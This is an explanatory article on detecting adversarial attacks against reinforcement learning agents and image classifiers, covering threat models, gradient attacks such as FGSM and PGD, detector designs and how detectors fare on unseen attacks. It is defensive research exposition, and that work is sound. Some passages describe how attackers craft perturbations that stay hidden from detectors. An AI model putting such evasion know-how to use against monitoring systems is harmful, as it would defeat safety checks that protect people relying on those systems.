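# Detecting adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents without knowing the attack distribution

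## What is an adversarial-example detector, and what does it protect in reinforcement learning?

An adversarial-example detector checks a machine-learning model's inputs or behaviour for signs of deliberate tampering and raises an alarm when it finds them. In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent, a program that has learned by trial and error to take a series of actions, such as playing a video game or steering a vehicle. The detector protects the information the agent receives about its surroundings. If someone alters the camera image or position reading the agent relies on, the agent can make disastrous choices even though its program is working as designed.

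An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave it. A caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the labels as "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after. The pattern changed each value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes work because they add up. If a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum will raise it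 by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

The same kind of attack works on reinforcement learning agents. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that play Atari games from the screen image. In Pong, an agent that would have moved its paddle correctly missed the ball after they altered the image. When they allowed large changes to a few pixels, the best alteration added a false ball below the real one. Across four games and three training algorithms, changes of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 often cut the agent's score by half or more. Rounding the image to 8 bits removes changes that small, so an attacker could not deliver them through an ordinary image file and would need access to the numbers further inside the system.

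### States, actions and altered observations

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. Its parts are easy to see in Pong. The state sₜ is the situation at step t: where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving. The action aₜ is what the agent does with its paddle. The transition function p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each possible next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. Each step brings a reward rₜ, for instance +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The policy π(a | s) is the rule by which the agent chooses: the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, in which later rewards usually count for less:

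G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, also allow for the agent receiving only a partial observation oₜ of the state, as most real tasks require. The notation below assumes the simpler case in which the unattacked observation is the state itself.

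An observation attack alters oₜ and leaves sₜ alone. One step of an attacked episode then runs as follows.

- The attacker draws a false observation, oₜ ~ ν(· | sₜ), from a set B(sₜ) of permitted alterations.
- The agent acts on what it received: aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ).
- The environment moves on from the true state: sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ).

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models attacks on an agent's observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It uses the example of a car that plans its route from satellite positioning. Suppose the car is one metre from a wall, but an altered reading places it three metres away. The policy chooses an action that would be sound at three metres, and the car carries out that action while it is only one metre from the wall.

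The set B(s) limits how much the attacker may change, and without such a limit the problem is trivial. In a common additive version, oₜ = sₜ + φₜ, where the length of φₜ may not exceed a budget B at any step. Zhang and colleagues mainly analyse an attacker who always alters a given state in the same way, and prove that such an attacker can do as much damage as one who randomises. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses an attacker who randomises, and a different letter for ν. Randomness becomes useful when the attacker also wants to stay hidden. For that purpose, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, let ν depend on the current state and on everything the agent has observed and done so far.

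When ν and π are both fixed, they combine into a single rule that maps true states to actions. An attacked agent therefore behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with a different, worse policy. The attack also changes which states the agent reaches, and so changes the data that a detector later receives.

### How attackers compute the alteration

A few attack methods recur in the literature, and most of them limit the size of the change by one of three measures. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains these measures for images. L₀ counts the altered pixels, L₂ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

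- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the model's error on the input x and the gradient ∇ₓJ shows which way to move each value to increase that error.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the result back inside the permitted set; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone.
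- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change δ that works, by minimising ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f falls to zero or below exactly when the model gives the output that the attacker wants.
- A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed one for each of six image classifiers, and under an L∞ limit each pattern changed the label of 78% to 94% of images that had played no part in its computation.

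The gradient methods need a correct label to push the model away from, but a game frame has none. Huang and colleagues instead treated the agent's preferred action as correct, which assumes that the agent plays well. They computed some attacks with full access to the agent's network (white-box attacks) and others on a substitute network they had trained for the same game (black-box attacks). The black-box attacks were weaker but still damaging in most games.

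The attacker also has limited time. At 60 frames a second, a new image arrives about every 17 milliseconds, too soon for a long search such as Carlini and Wagner's to finish. Universal perturbations avoid this problem because the attacker computes the pattern beforehand and then only adds it to each image. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) reports that adding the pattern took about 0.027 milliseconds and that, with an L∞ limit of 0.01, it could eliminate an agent's entire return in the Atari games tested. These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker copied the agent's network and recorded one episode of its play.

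### Which attacks count

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five possible targets for attackers: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy. The detectors examined here mostly protect the observations of a trained and deployed agent. Two related problems look similar but need different remedies.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) gives the example of an attacker who alters the rewards during training so that the agent learns a policy the attacker chose. The trained agent may then misbehave even on genuine observations. A detector calibrated on that agent's ordinary behaviour would classify the misbehaviour as normal.

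An opponent in a shared environment can attack an agent without altering its observations. Tekgul and Marchal cite work in which researchers trained an opponent to exploit a victim agent's weaknesses in competitive games. The opponent makes only legal moves, which change the true state, and the victim observes that state correctly. A detector may still raise an alarm if the situation is unusual enough.

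### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector computes a numerical score from an observation or a stretch of behaviour and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. For the car near the wall, the score could be the distance between the position that the satellite receiver reports and the position that the car's speed and steering imply, with an alarm above two metres. A designer may fit the score with examples of attacks (an attack-trained detector) or with data from unattacked operation alone (a normal-only detector). An alarm from either kind of detector does not prove an attack, since a failing receiver would also raise this score.

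Suppose that someone tests a detector on 1,000 steps, of which an attacker altered 100. The figures are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked steps | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unattacked steps | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacked steps that raise an alarm, 90/100 or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of unattacked steps that raise one, 18/900 or 2%. Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a missed attack a type II error. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks.

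Whether a false positive rate of 2% is low depends on how often attacks happen and on whether the rate is measured per step or per episode. In the table, 90 of the 108 alarms are genuine. If the attacker altered only one step in 1,000, the same detector would produce about 2,000 false alarms for every 90 genuine ones. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of an episode. If errors were independent, an unattacked episode of 200 steps would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Errors at neighbouring steps are seldom independent, so the true figure will differ, but per-step and per-episode rates are clearly not comparable, and a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which it is.

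Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one, with ties counting half. For example, if three attacked cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three unattacked ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacked case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Computing the AUROC requires attacked cases, so it always measures performance against some particular attack, which may differ from the unknown attacks a detector will face. It also averages over thresholds that no operator would use,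 so a detector can have an AUROC of 0.95 and still miss most attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### What an alarm is for

An alarm helps only if it leads to a useful response. The simplest response is to stop, which a robot arm can often do with little harm but a car in fast traffic cannot. Another is to hand control to a person or a more cautious program. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which a master agent looks for signs of an adversary and switches between several sub-policies. Schott and colleagues describe a safety shield as a mechanism that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Such a shield could serve as the cautious program, provided that it does not depend on the observation under attack.

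The system can also discard the suspect observation and act on a replacement. Visual Foresight, an early defence for game-playing agents, predicts the current frame from previous ones and can use the prediction in place of the received frame. It restored performance under earlier attacks, but Tekgul and Marchal found that it did not under universal perturbations. Replacement also works only for a limited time, because the predictions become less accurate during a long attack.

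The response to an alarm determines how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. Replacing one frame with a good prediction does almost no harm, so false alarms can be frequent. If each alarm stops a production line, even one false alarm a day may be too many.

### Why robust training is not enough

The main alternative to detection is to train a model that gives the right output despite the attack. Mądry and colleagues choose the model's parameters to minimise the error that remains after an attacker makes the worst permitted alteration to each input. A model that keeps this worst-case error small is safe against every permitted alteration, whatever method produced it, and Mądry and colleagues complain that the detectors of their day came with no comparable guarantee. The guarantee for trained models doesn't cover alterations outside the permitted set, and it is hard to achieve even within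 it. In 2017, their best classifier for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack, though later methods have raised that figure.

Agents proved harder to train in this way. Zhang and colleagues report that adding attacked observations to the training data often made learning unstable or gave little protection. In one earlier attempt on Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, this training raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which penalises the policy for changing its action probabilities when the observation moves within B(s), did much better. But Tekgul and Marchal tested agents trained with this kind of penalty and found that protection weakened once the perturbation limit reached 0.05. In Pong, universal perturbations of that size completely destroyed performance.

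Making a policy robust can also lower its return when nobody is attacking. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack. A policy that acts at random still earns something under attack, but its return is mediocre even without one. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state against the strongest attacker. A working detector can avoid part of this trade-off by letting the agent keep its best ordinary policy and switch to a cautious one only after an alarm.

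Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore propose using robust policies to withstand small alterations, and detection followed by a security response to handle alterations too large for those policies. They compare this to intrusion detection in computer networks. The approach relies on large alterations being noticeable. An attacker who knows about it will look for alterations that are large enough to defeat the policy but still resemble normal operation, and Franzmeyer and colleagues designed their own attacks this way.

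## Where does knowledge of the attack enter a detector?

Knowledge of an attack enters a detector most obviously through training on attacked inputs. It also enters less visibly, when designers use it to set a threshold, tune a parameter or decide what to measure.

### The best test needs both distributions

Let p₀(x) be the probability density of an input or score x in normal operation, and p₁(x) its density under attack. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, of all detectors with the same false positive rate, the one with the highest true positive rate raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) exceeds a threshold. Adding a small range of x to the values that trigger an alarm increases the false positive rate in proportion to p₀(x) and the true positive rate in proportion to p₁(x). The designer therefore gets the most detections by adding the values with the highest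 ratio first and stopping when the false positive rate reaches its limit. Records of normal operation provide an estimate of p₀ but no information about p₁.

In the example of the car near the wall, now let x be the reported distance minus the expected distance, in units of the usual error. Suppose that in normal operation x follows N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker who wants the car to hit the wall makes the wall seem further away, which adds 2 to x. The likelihood ratio is then e^(2x−2). This rises with x, so the best detector raises an alarm when x is above a cut-off. A cut-off of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and catches about 37% of these attacks.

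Another attacker might make the wall seem closer, so that the car swerves into the next lane. This subtracts 2 from x, and the detector catches about 8 such attacks in a million, so it raises alarms less often than when nobody is attacking. A two-sided detector, which raises an alarm when x is above 2.58 or below −2.58, has the same false positive rate and catches about 28% of attacks in either direction. Not knowing the direction therefore lowers the detection rate from 37% to 28%. A designer who knows that the shift is positive doesn't need to know its size, because the cut-off of 2.33 is best for every positive shift.

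The loss in detection from not knowing the attack grows steeply when a detector uses many scores. Suppose a detector with a 1% false alarm rate computes ten independent scores, each following N(0,1) in normal operation, and an attack moves them a total distance of 2 in some direction. A designer who knows the direction can weight the scores to match it and still catch 37% of attacks. Without that knowledge, the designer can sum the squares of the scores, which treats all directions alike but catches only about 8%. With 100 scores, the sum of squares catches about 2%, barely more than the false alarm rate.

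Designers with no estimate of p₁ often build a detector that raises an alarm whenever p₀(x) is low. This is the Neyman-Pearson test for an attacker whose inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, so it too contains a guess about the attack. It misses attacks that make the data look too ordinary, such as one that replaces a noisy position reading with a noise-free one.

### Attack samples as training labels

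A designer can supply p₁ by generating attacks and training on them. Researchers developed most of the detectors described here for image classifiers, whose inputs resemble the screen images that a game-playing agent receives. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to an inner layer of a classifier. They made an adversarial copy of each of 45,000 CIFAR10 images, labelled the originals 0 and the copies 1, and trained the detector to tell them apart while leaving the classifier unchanged. With equal numbers of each, the ideal output of such a network is p₁(x)/(p₀(x) + p₁(x)), which increases with the likelihood ratio. The network therefore approximates the best test, but for the attack used in training. When half the test images were originals and half were altered by that same attack, the detector's accuracy was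 above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's own accuracy below 30%.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, instead gave the classifier an extra output class for adversarial examples and made a third of each training batch adversarial. On the MNIST handwritten digits, they trained with FGSM examples of size 0.275. The classifier then put 99.8% of FGSM examples of size 0.2 in the extra class. Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the designer needs data about an attack before training, so the method remains vulnerable to new attacks.

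Grosse and colleagues also tested a method that needs no attack samples in advance. It compares a batch of suspect inputs with a batch of normal ones by their maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two batches' average values for any function in a chosen family. Fifty attacked inputs were usually enough to reveal a difference, although the test can't show which inputs are adversarial. Even with batches of 500, it failed to detect an attack that changed about one pixel per digit to fool a decision tree. The discrepancy was 0.100 for these digits and 0.105 for unaltered ones. Another family of functions might have revealed the change, but a designer has to choose the family without knowing what the attacker will alter.

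### Weights, thresholds and settings

Other detectors compute their scores from normal data and use attacks only to combine them. One example is the detector in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). At each layer of the network, it measures the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k from the input to its k nearest normal examples and computes

LID = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹.

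This estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. For points spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the distance quadruples the count, so the estimate is about 2. An input away from the sheet is almost equally far from all its neighbours, which makes the logarithms small and the estimate large. Calculating these estimates requires no attacks, but the last step trains a classifier on the estimates from all layers, with adversarial examples as one class and normal and randomly noisy examples as the other.

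The Mahalanobis detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also computes one score per layer. At layer ℓ it describes the normal examples of each class c by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and scores an input by its distance from the nearest class:

M_ℓ(x) = −min_c (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c),

where f_ℓ(x) is the layer's output. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal data vary little. Before computing the score, the method also nudges the input slightly towards the nearest class. It then combines the layer scores using weights from logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

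Those weights correspond to the direction in the ten-score example, and the right direction depends on the attack. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) fitted such weights on labelled attacks for three kinds of detector and also measured how well each layer performed alone. In one of their two networks, the middle layers separated FGSM examples best in all three image collections. For the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, the last layer appeared to matter most. For the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer, the best layer varied with the image collection. Craighero and colleagues concede that choosing weights for an unknown attack may be impossible.

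A threshold can carry the same kind of knowledge. Feature squeezing compares a classifier's output q for an input with its output for a simplified copy, for instance one with fewer colours:

score = |q(x) − q(squeeze(x))|₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) set the threshold for the highest accuracy on data that were half adversarial. In the car example, this procedure would put the cut-off at 1 for an expected shift of 2, and at 2 for an expected shift of 4. The false positive rate would be 16% in the first case and 2% in the second, purely because the designer expected a different attack. The procedure also assumes that half of all inputs are attacks. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that most real inputs are benign, and sets the threshold so that at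 most 5% of legitimate examples exceed it. This needs no attack data.

Tuning on attack data can make a detector attack-trained even if it appears to use only normal data. Craighero and colleagues' own detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. But they chose its two main parameters by accuracy on a set that included attacks. One parameter controls the share of normal points that may fall outside the boundary, and the other controls the boundary's shape. Metzen and colleagues similarly attached their detector to a later layer for the DeepFool attack because it worked better there.

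### Features chosen with attacks in mind

A designer can also use knowledge of attacks to choose what a detector measures, even without giving it any attack samples. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much ordinary images vary along them. They found that adversarial images put abnormal weight on the low-ranked directions. A designer could use normal images alone to set the threshold for a detector based on this finding, but the choice to measure those directions would still come from known attacks. The measurement would miss an attacker who avoids them. Hendrycks and Gimpel accept this, but argue that avoiding the detector at least forces the attacker to make a less abnormal image.

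*The Odds are Odd* presents a test that designers can calibrate with random noise instead of attacks. The test relies on anomalies that appear particularly when an attacker searches for the most effective alteration within a size limit. An attacker who uses a less effective alteration may therefore produce weaker anomalies.

### What normal-only detectors still assume

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. If it has learned only from normal examples, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. *MagNet* (2017) therefore uses the reconstruction error as a score. One reason it models only normal examples is that an earlier detector, trained on slightly altered images, had classified many normal ones as adversarial. But a small alteration may also produce a small reconstruction error. *MagNet* acknowledges that the score is weaker in such cases and adds a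 second one, which compares the classifier's output for the input with its output for the reconstruction. Both scores rely on the autoencoder removing at least part of the alteration when it rebuilds the image. In reinforcement learning, the reconstruction error would also rise when the agent reached a genuine situation missing from the normal data.

In *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (Ko and Lim, 2021), autoencoders rebuild saliency maps instead of images. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's answer. Ko and Lim trained one autoencoder per digit on maps from normal MNIST images and tested the same ten autoencoders on three attacks. At an alteration size of 0.1, the average AUROC was 0.96 for FGSM and 0.99 for both PGD and the momentum iterative method. These are good results for detectors trained without attack samples,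 but all three attacks follow the sign of the classifier's gradient, so the test gives little evidence about attacks that work differently. Ko and Lim also assume that an alteration makes the map look unusual, and an attacker could try to fool the classifier while keeping the map normal.

Surveys usually sort detectors by whether adversarial examples were used to train them. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) and *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) both call the two groups supervised and unsupervised. The division is useful, but it doesn't show how much a designer has to know about the attack in each case.

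| Detector | Where its designers use attack samples | Assumed effect of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | Training labels, choice of layer | A pattern similar to that of the training attack |
| Grosse and colleagues, extra class | Training labels | A pattern similar to that of the training attack |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Final classifier | Nearly equal distances to normal neighbours |
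| Mahalanobis score | Layer weights, size of the nudge | Layer outputs far from every class |
| One-class support vector machine of Craighero and colleagues | Layer weights, boundary parameters | Layer outputs outside the normal boundary |
| *Feature Squeezing* | Choice of simplifications | An output that changes when the input is simplified |
| *MagNet* | None in fitting | Poor reconstruction, or an output that changes after it |
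| Ko and Lim | None in fitting | An unusual saliency map |

*Feature Squeezing* sets its threshold without using attack examples, but its designers still have to pick a combination of simplifications that works against a range of possible attacks.

### Threat model and attack distribution

Even a normal-only detector needs a threat model, because a detector can't protect against an attacker with unlimited powers. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, a threat model can specify what the attacker knows about the target model (everything, only its training data, or only its inputs and outputs), how much they know about the detector (nothing, part of its design, or all of it), and whether they want one particular wrong output or any wrong output. For observation attacks, the threat model also fixes the permitted set B(s). It doesn't determine ν, the rule the attacker uses to pick an observation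 from that set, and a detector's p₁ depends on ν.

Granese and colleagues illustrate the difference with two overlapping clouds of points and a simple classifier. They attacked the classifier with PGD, once to make it wrong and once to make it uncertain. Training a detector on the first attack and testing it on the second reduced accuracy from 71% to 62%, and the reverse reduced it from 87% to 63%. The two attacks had different size limits, 1.2 and 5, but a threat model that allows changes of up to 5 covers both.

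A threat model alone can still support a guarantee. Suppose a designer knows that an attacker will shift the car's score by 2, but not in which direction. The two-sided detector catches 28% of attacks in either direction, and no detector with a 1% false positive rate has a higher worst-case detection rate. To prove this, suppose the attacker picks the direction by tossing a coin. The likelihood ratio is then e⁻²(e²ˣ + e⁻²ˣ)/2, which grows as x moves away from zero on either side, so the two-sided detector is the best against this attacker. Any other detector catches at most 28% on average over the two directions, and so at most 28% in the direction where it does worse.

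### When attack samples help

Attack samples are informative, and ignoring them can make a detector worse. In the car example, the one-sided detector does better overall if more than about 76% of attacks shift the score upwards. That might well be the case if the attacker gains only when the car hits the wall, because making the wall seem closer is then pointless and the designer can safely ignore it. A forecast of the attacks may also hold if most attackers use the same published tools. It is much less reliable against an adaptive attacker, who can learn which direction the detector ignores and shift the score that way.

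Training on one attack can also help against others. Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on the L∞ version of DeepFool, using ten classes of larger photographs. Its accuracy was between 81% and 91% on all five attacks they tried, four of which it had not trained on. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2017) likewise reports that a classifier trained on one kind of attack detected a completely different kind. How well this works depends on how much the attacks have in common, and results on other pairs of attacks are much worse.

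Correctly forecasting the attack does not guarantee a good detector either. In the same tests, Metzen and colleagues trained one detector on a weak version of an iterative attack, and it did no better than chance against that version. Another detector, trained on a stronger version, reached 78% on the weak one. The weak version was evidently detectable, even though training on it directly did not produce a working detector.

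Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, broaden the objection from the 2018 survey. They argue that detectors trained on adversarial examples work against the attacks in their training data, but usually depend on prior knowledge of the threat model and can perform worse when attackers adapt or invent new methods. Strictly, these detectors are fragile because they depend on knowledge of the attack distribution. Li and Shoukry's own detector, KoALA, also depends on a threat model.

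KoALA uses two measures to compare an image's embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents it, with the average embedding of each class. Kullback-Leibler divergence responds to small changes spread over many numbers, while an L₀-style count responds to large changes in a few. KoALA raises an alarm if the two measures give different classes. The only training is a short adjustment of the network on clean images. Li and Shoukry prove that an attacker can't make both measures give the same wrong class if the classes are far enough apart and several other conditions hold. These include a limit on the total change to the embedding and a limit on the change to each number of 3/16 of its original value. Under these conditions, the proof holds for any attack distribution.

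The proof also assumes that the two measures agree on clean images, so it doesn't rule out false alarms when they disagree. On CIFAR10, KoALA caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were genuine. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, it caught 94% of attacks, but only 71% of its alarms were genuine. If the Tiny-ImageNet test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, about 38% of the clean ones raised an alarm.

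## What happens when a trained detector meets an attack it has not seen?

A detector trained on one attack may keep nearly all its accuracy on another, or it may do no better than chance. The outcome depends on whether the new attack disturbs what the detector learned to measure. Detectors do worst against attackers who learn from the detectors' mistakes, as tests on simulated power grids show.

### Tests on image classifiers

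In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy trained three detectors on FGSM examples and tested them on seven other attacks. Their own, the transport detector, treats a classifier as a system that moves each image through space, one step per block of layers. It records the length of each step and its angle to a fixed direction. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learns to separate attacked images from normal ones from these measurements. The other two were the Mahalanobis score and a detector based on natural scene statistics, which describe how pixel values vary after a correction for local brightness and contrast.

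The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR10 for six of the seven attacks. In each cell, the first figure is for a detector trained on the attack it was tested on, and the second is for one trained only on FGSM. Half the test images were unattacked, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Test attack | Transport | Mahalanobis | Natural scene statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 97.5% → 96.0% | 86.8% → 77.2% | 95.0% → 93.9% |
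| Auto-PGD, a form of PGD | 94.1% → 89.3% | 82.1% → 77.3% | 94.3% → 92.1% |
| AutoAttack, a set of several attacks | 88.9% → 85.1% | 80.5% → 72.1% | 88.8% → 51.8% |
| DeepFool | 100.0% → 91.0% | 91.5% → 80.1% | 99.8% → 51.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.0% → 93.2% | 85.6% → 79.9% | 93.9% → 50.8% |
| HopSkipJump, which only queries the classifier | 99.9% → 93.0% | 85.5% → 79.7% | 99.7% → 52.1% |

The natural-scene-statistics detector kept its accuracy on the two close relatives of FGSM but fell to near chance on the other four attacks. It scored 94.6% on FGSM, which is possible only if it raised false alarms on fewer than 11% of normal images. Its 51% accuracy on Carlini-Wagner examples therefore means it caught at most about 13% of them, a detection rate less than two percentage points above its false alarm rate. The transport detector did much better, though its accuracy on Carlini-Wagner examples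 fell from 97% to 78% on CIFAR100, a harder image collection with 100 classes.

Aldahdooh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a natural-scene-statistics detector on L∞ PGD examples with six perturbation sizes. On MNIST, it caught every FGSM, basic iterative and L∞ PGD example with no false alarms. But it caught only 65% of PGD examples under the smallest L₁ limit tested, where L₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Detectors trained only on normal inputs can also fail this way. *MagNet* caught just 5% of the same L₁ examples. Aldahdooh and colleagues retrained the local intrinsic dimensionality detector for each attack, so their figures for it don't measure transfer.

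A detector can fail against a new attack even when that attack closely resembles the one used in training. Craighero and colleagues built ENAD, which combines local intrinsic dimensionality, the Mahalanobis score and their one-class support vector machine. They fitted all its weights and settings on FGSM, then tested it on other attacks. ENAD performed worst against the basic iterative method on CIFAR100.

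| Detector | AUROC when fitted on the basic iterative method | AUROC when fitted on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ENAD | 0.99 | 0.60 |

An AUROC of 0.31 means that the detector usually rated attacked images as more normal than unattacked ones. This one component made the combination far worse than either of the other two components. The likely cause is the choice of layer weights, since the most useful layers differed between the two attacks. This is an extreme case; with the same network on CIFAR10, fitting on FGSM lowered ENAD's AUROC on Carlini-Wagner examples only from 0.92 to 0.88.

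### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors transfer better on average, but they still do worse on some unseen attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained on FGSM averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient attacks. It did worse on TIPIM, an attack on face recognition, with a macro-F1 of 84%. Macro-F1 is an average over the attacked and normal classes that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Training on TIFGSM, a variant of FGSM, raised this score to 98%, but a designer who had never seen TIPIM would have had no way to know which training attack to choose.

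Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, round pixel values to nearby primes according to a secret key, then compare an image's neighbours in this rounded space with its neighbours in the classifier's embedding. They prove results about the mismatch that an attack causes, but the final decision comes from a support vector machine trained on attacks. After training on fast gradient and PGD examples, their detector was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four other attacks. Older detectors in the same test ranged from 45% to 94.5%, so some still fail on new attacks, as they did in the earlier studies. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports strong transfer from PGD to four other attacks.

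Most of these tests were run by the detectors' own designers, and the word "unseen" can be misleading. *NeuroTrace* (2026) distinguishes training on a mixture of attacks, which shows only that one detector can cover several known attacks, from training on white-box attacks and testing on black-box ones, which measures transfer.

### When to expect transfer

Transfer should work when a new attack changes the same features as the training attack, in the same direction. Consider again the detector with ten independent scores, which an attack moves a total distance of 2. If its weights match the direction of the training attack and a new attack moves the scores at an angle θ to that direction, the weighted score shifts by only 2cos θ. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate is then

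P(Z > 2.33 − 2cos θ), where Z follows N(0,1).

This gives detection rates of 37% at 0°, 28% at 30°, 9% at 60° and 1% at 90°, where the rate is no higher than the false alarm rate. Beyond 90° it is lower still. The unweighted sum of squares catches about 8% of attacks in any direction. Training on a known attack therefore helps if new attacks lie within roughly 60° of it, and hurts otherwise.

Real detectors are more complex, but the same reasoning explains much of the evidence. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full permitted amount, and its iterative variants often come close. This leaves a fine noise that shows up in pixel statistics. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack make smaller changes and leave much less noise. AutoAttack fits this explanation less well, because Karkar and colleagues gave it the same L∞ limit as FGSM and the natural-scene-statistics detector still failed on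 it.

The transport detector measures unusual movement through the network, which more attacks have in common. Karkar and colleagues argue that a successful adversarial example starts close to normal images of one class and ends up among those of another, so somewhere in the network it must move differently from its neighbours. This applies to any attack that changes the classifier's answer, whatever pattern it adds to the image.

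Improving detection of the training attack does not always improve detection of unseen attacks. Karkar and colleagues also trained classifiers to move normal images as little as possible, which made attacks easier to detect when the detector had trained on them. The benefit was smaller for unseen attacks, and accuracy sometimes fell. They suggest that the change made the features of the training attack less varied, so the detector learned too narrow a description of it.

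### Training on a broad family of artificial attacks

If one attack covers too few directions, a designer can generate noise that covers more. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) fit a normal distribution to the noise that FGSM adds to 1,000 images. For every batch of training images, they randomly alter the distribution's mean and covariance matrix and draw new noise from the result. They use a mask to keep the noise only at certain points, mainly around edges in prominent parts of the image, and add it to half the batch. The detector learns to separate these altered images from the untouched half.

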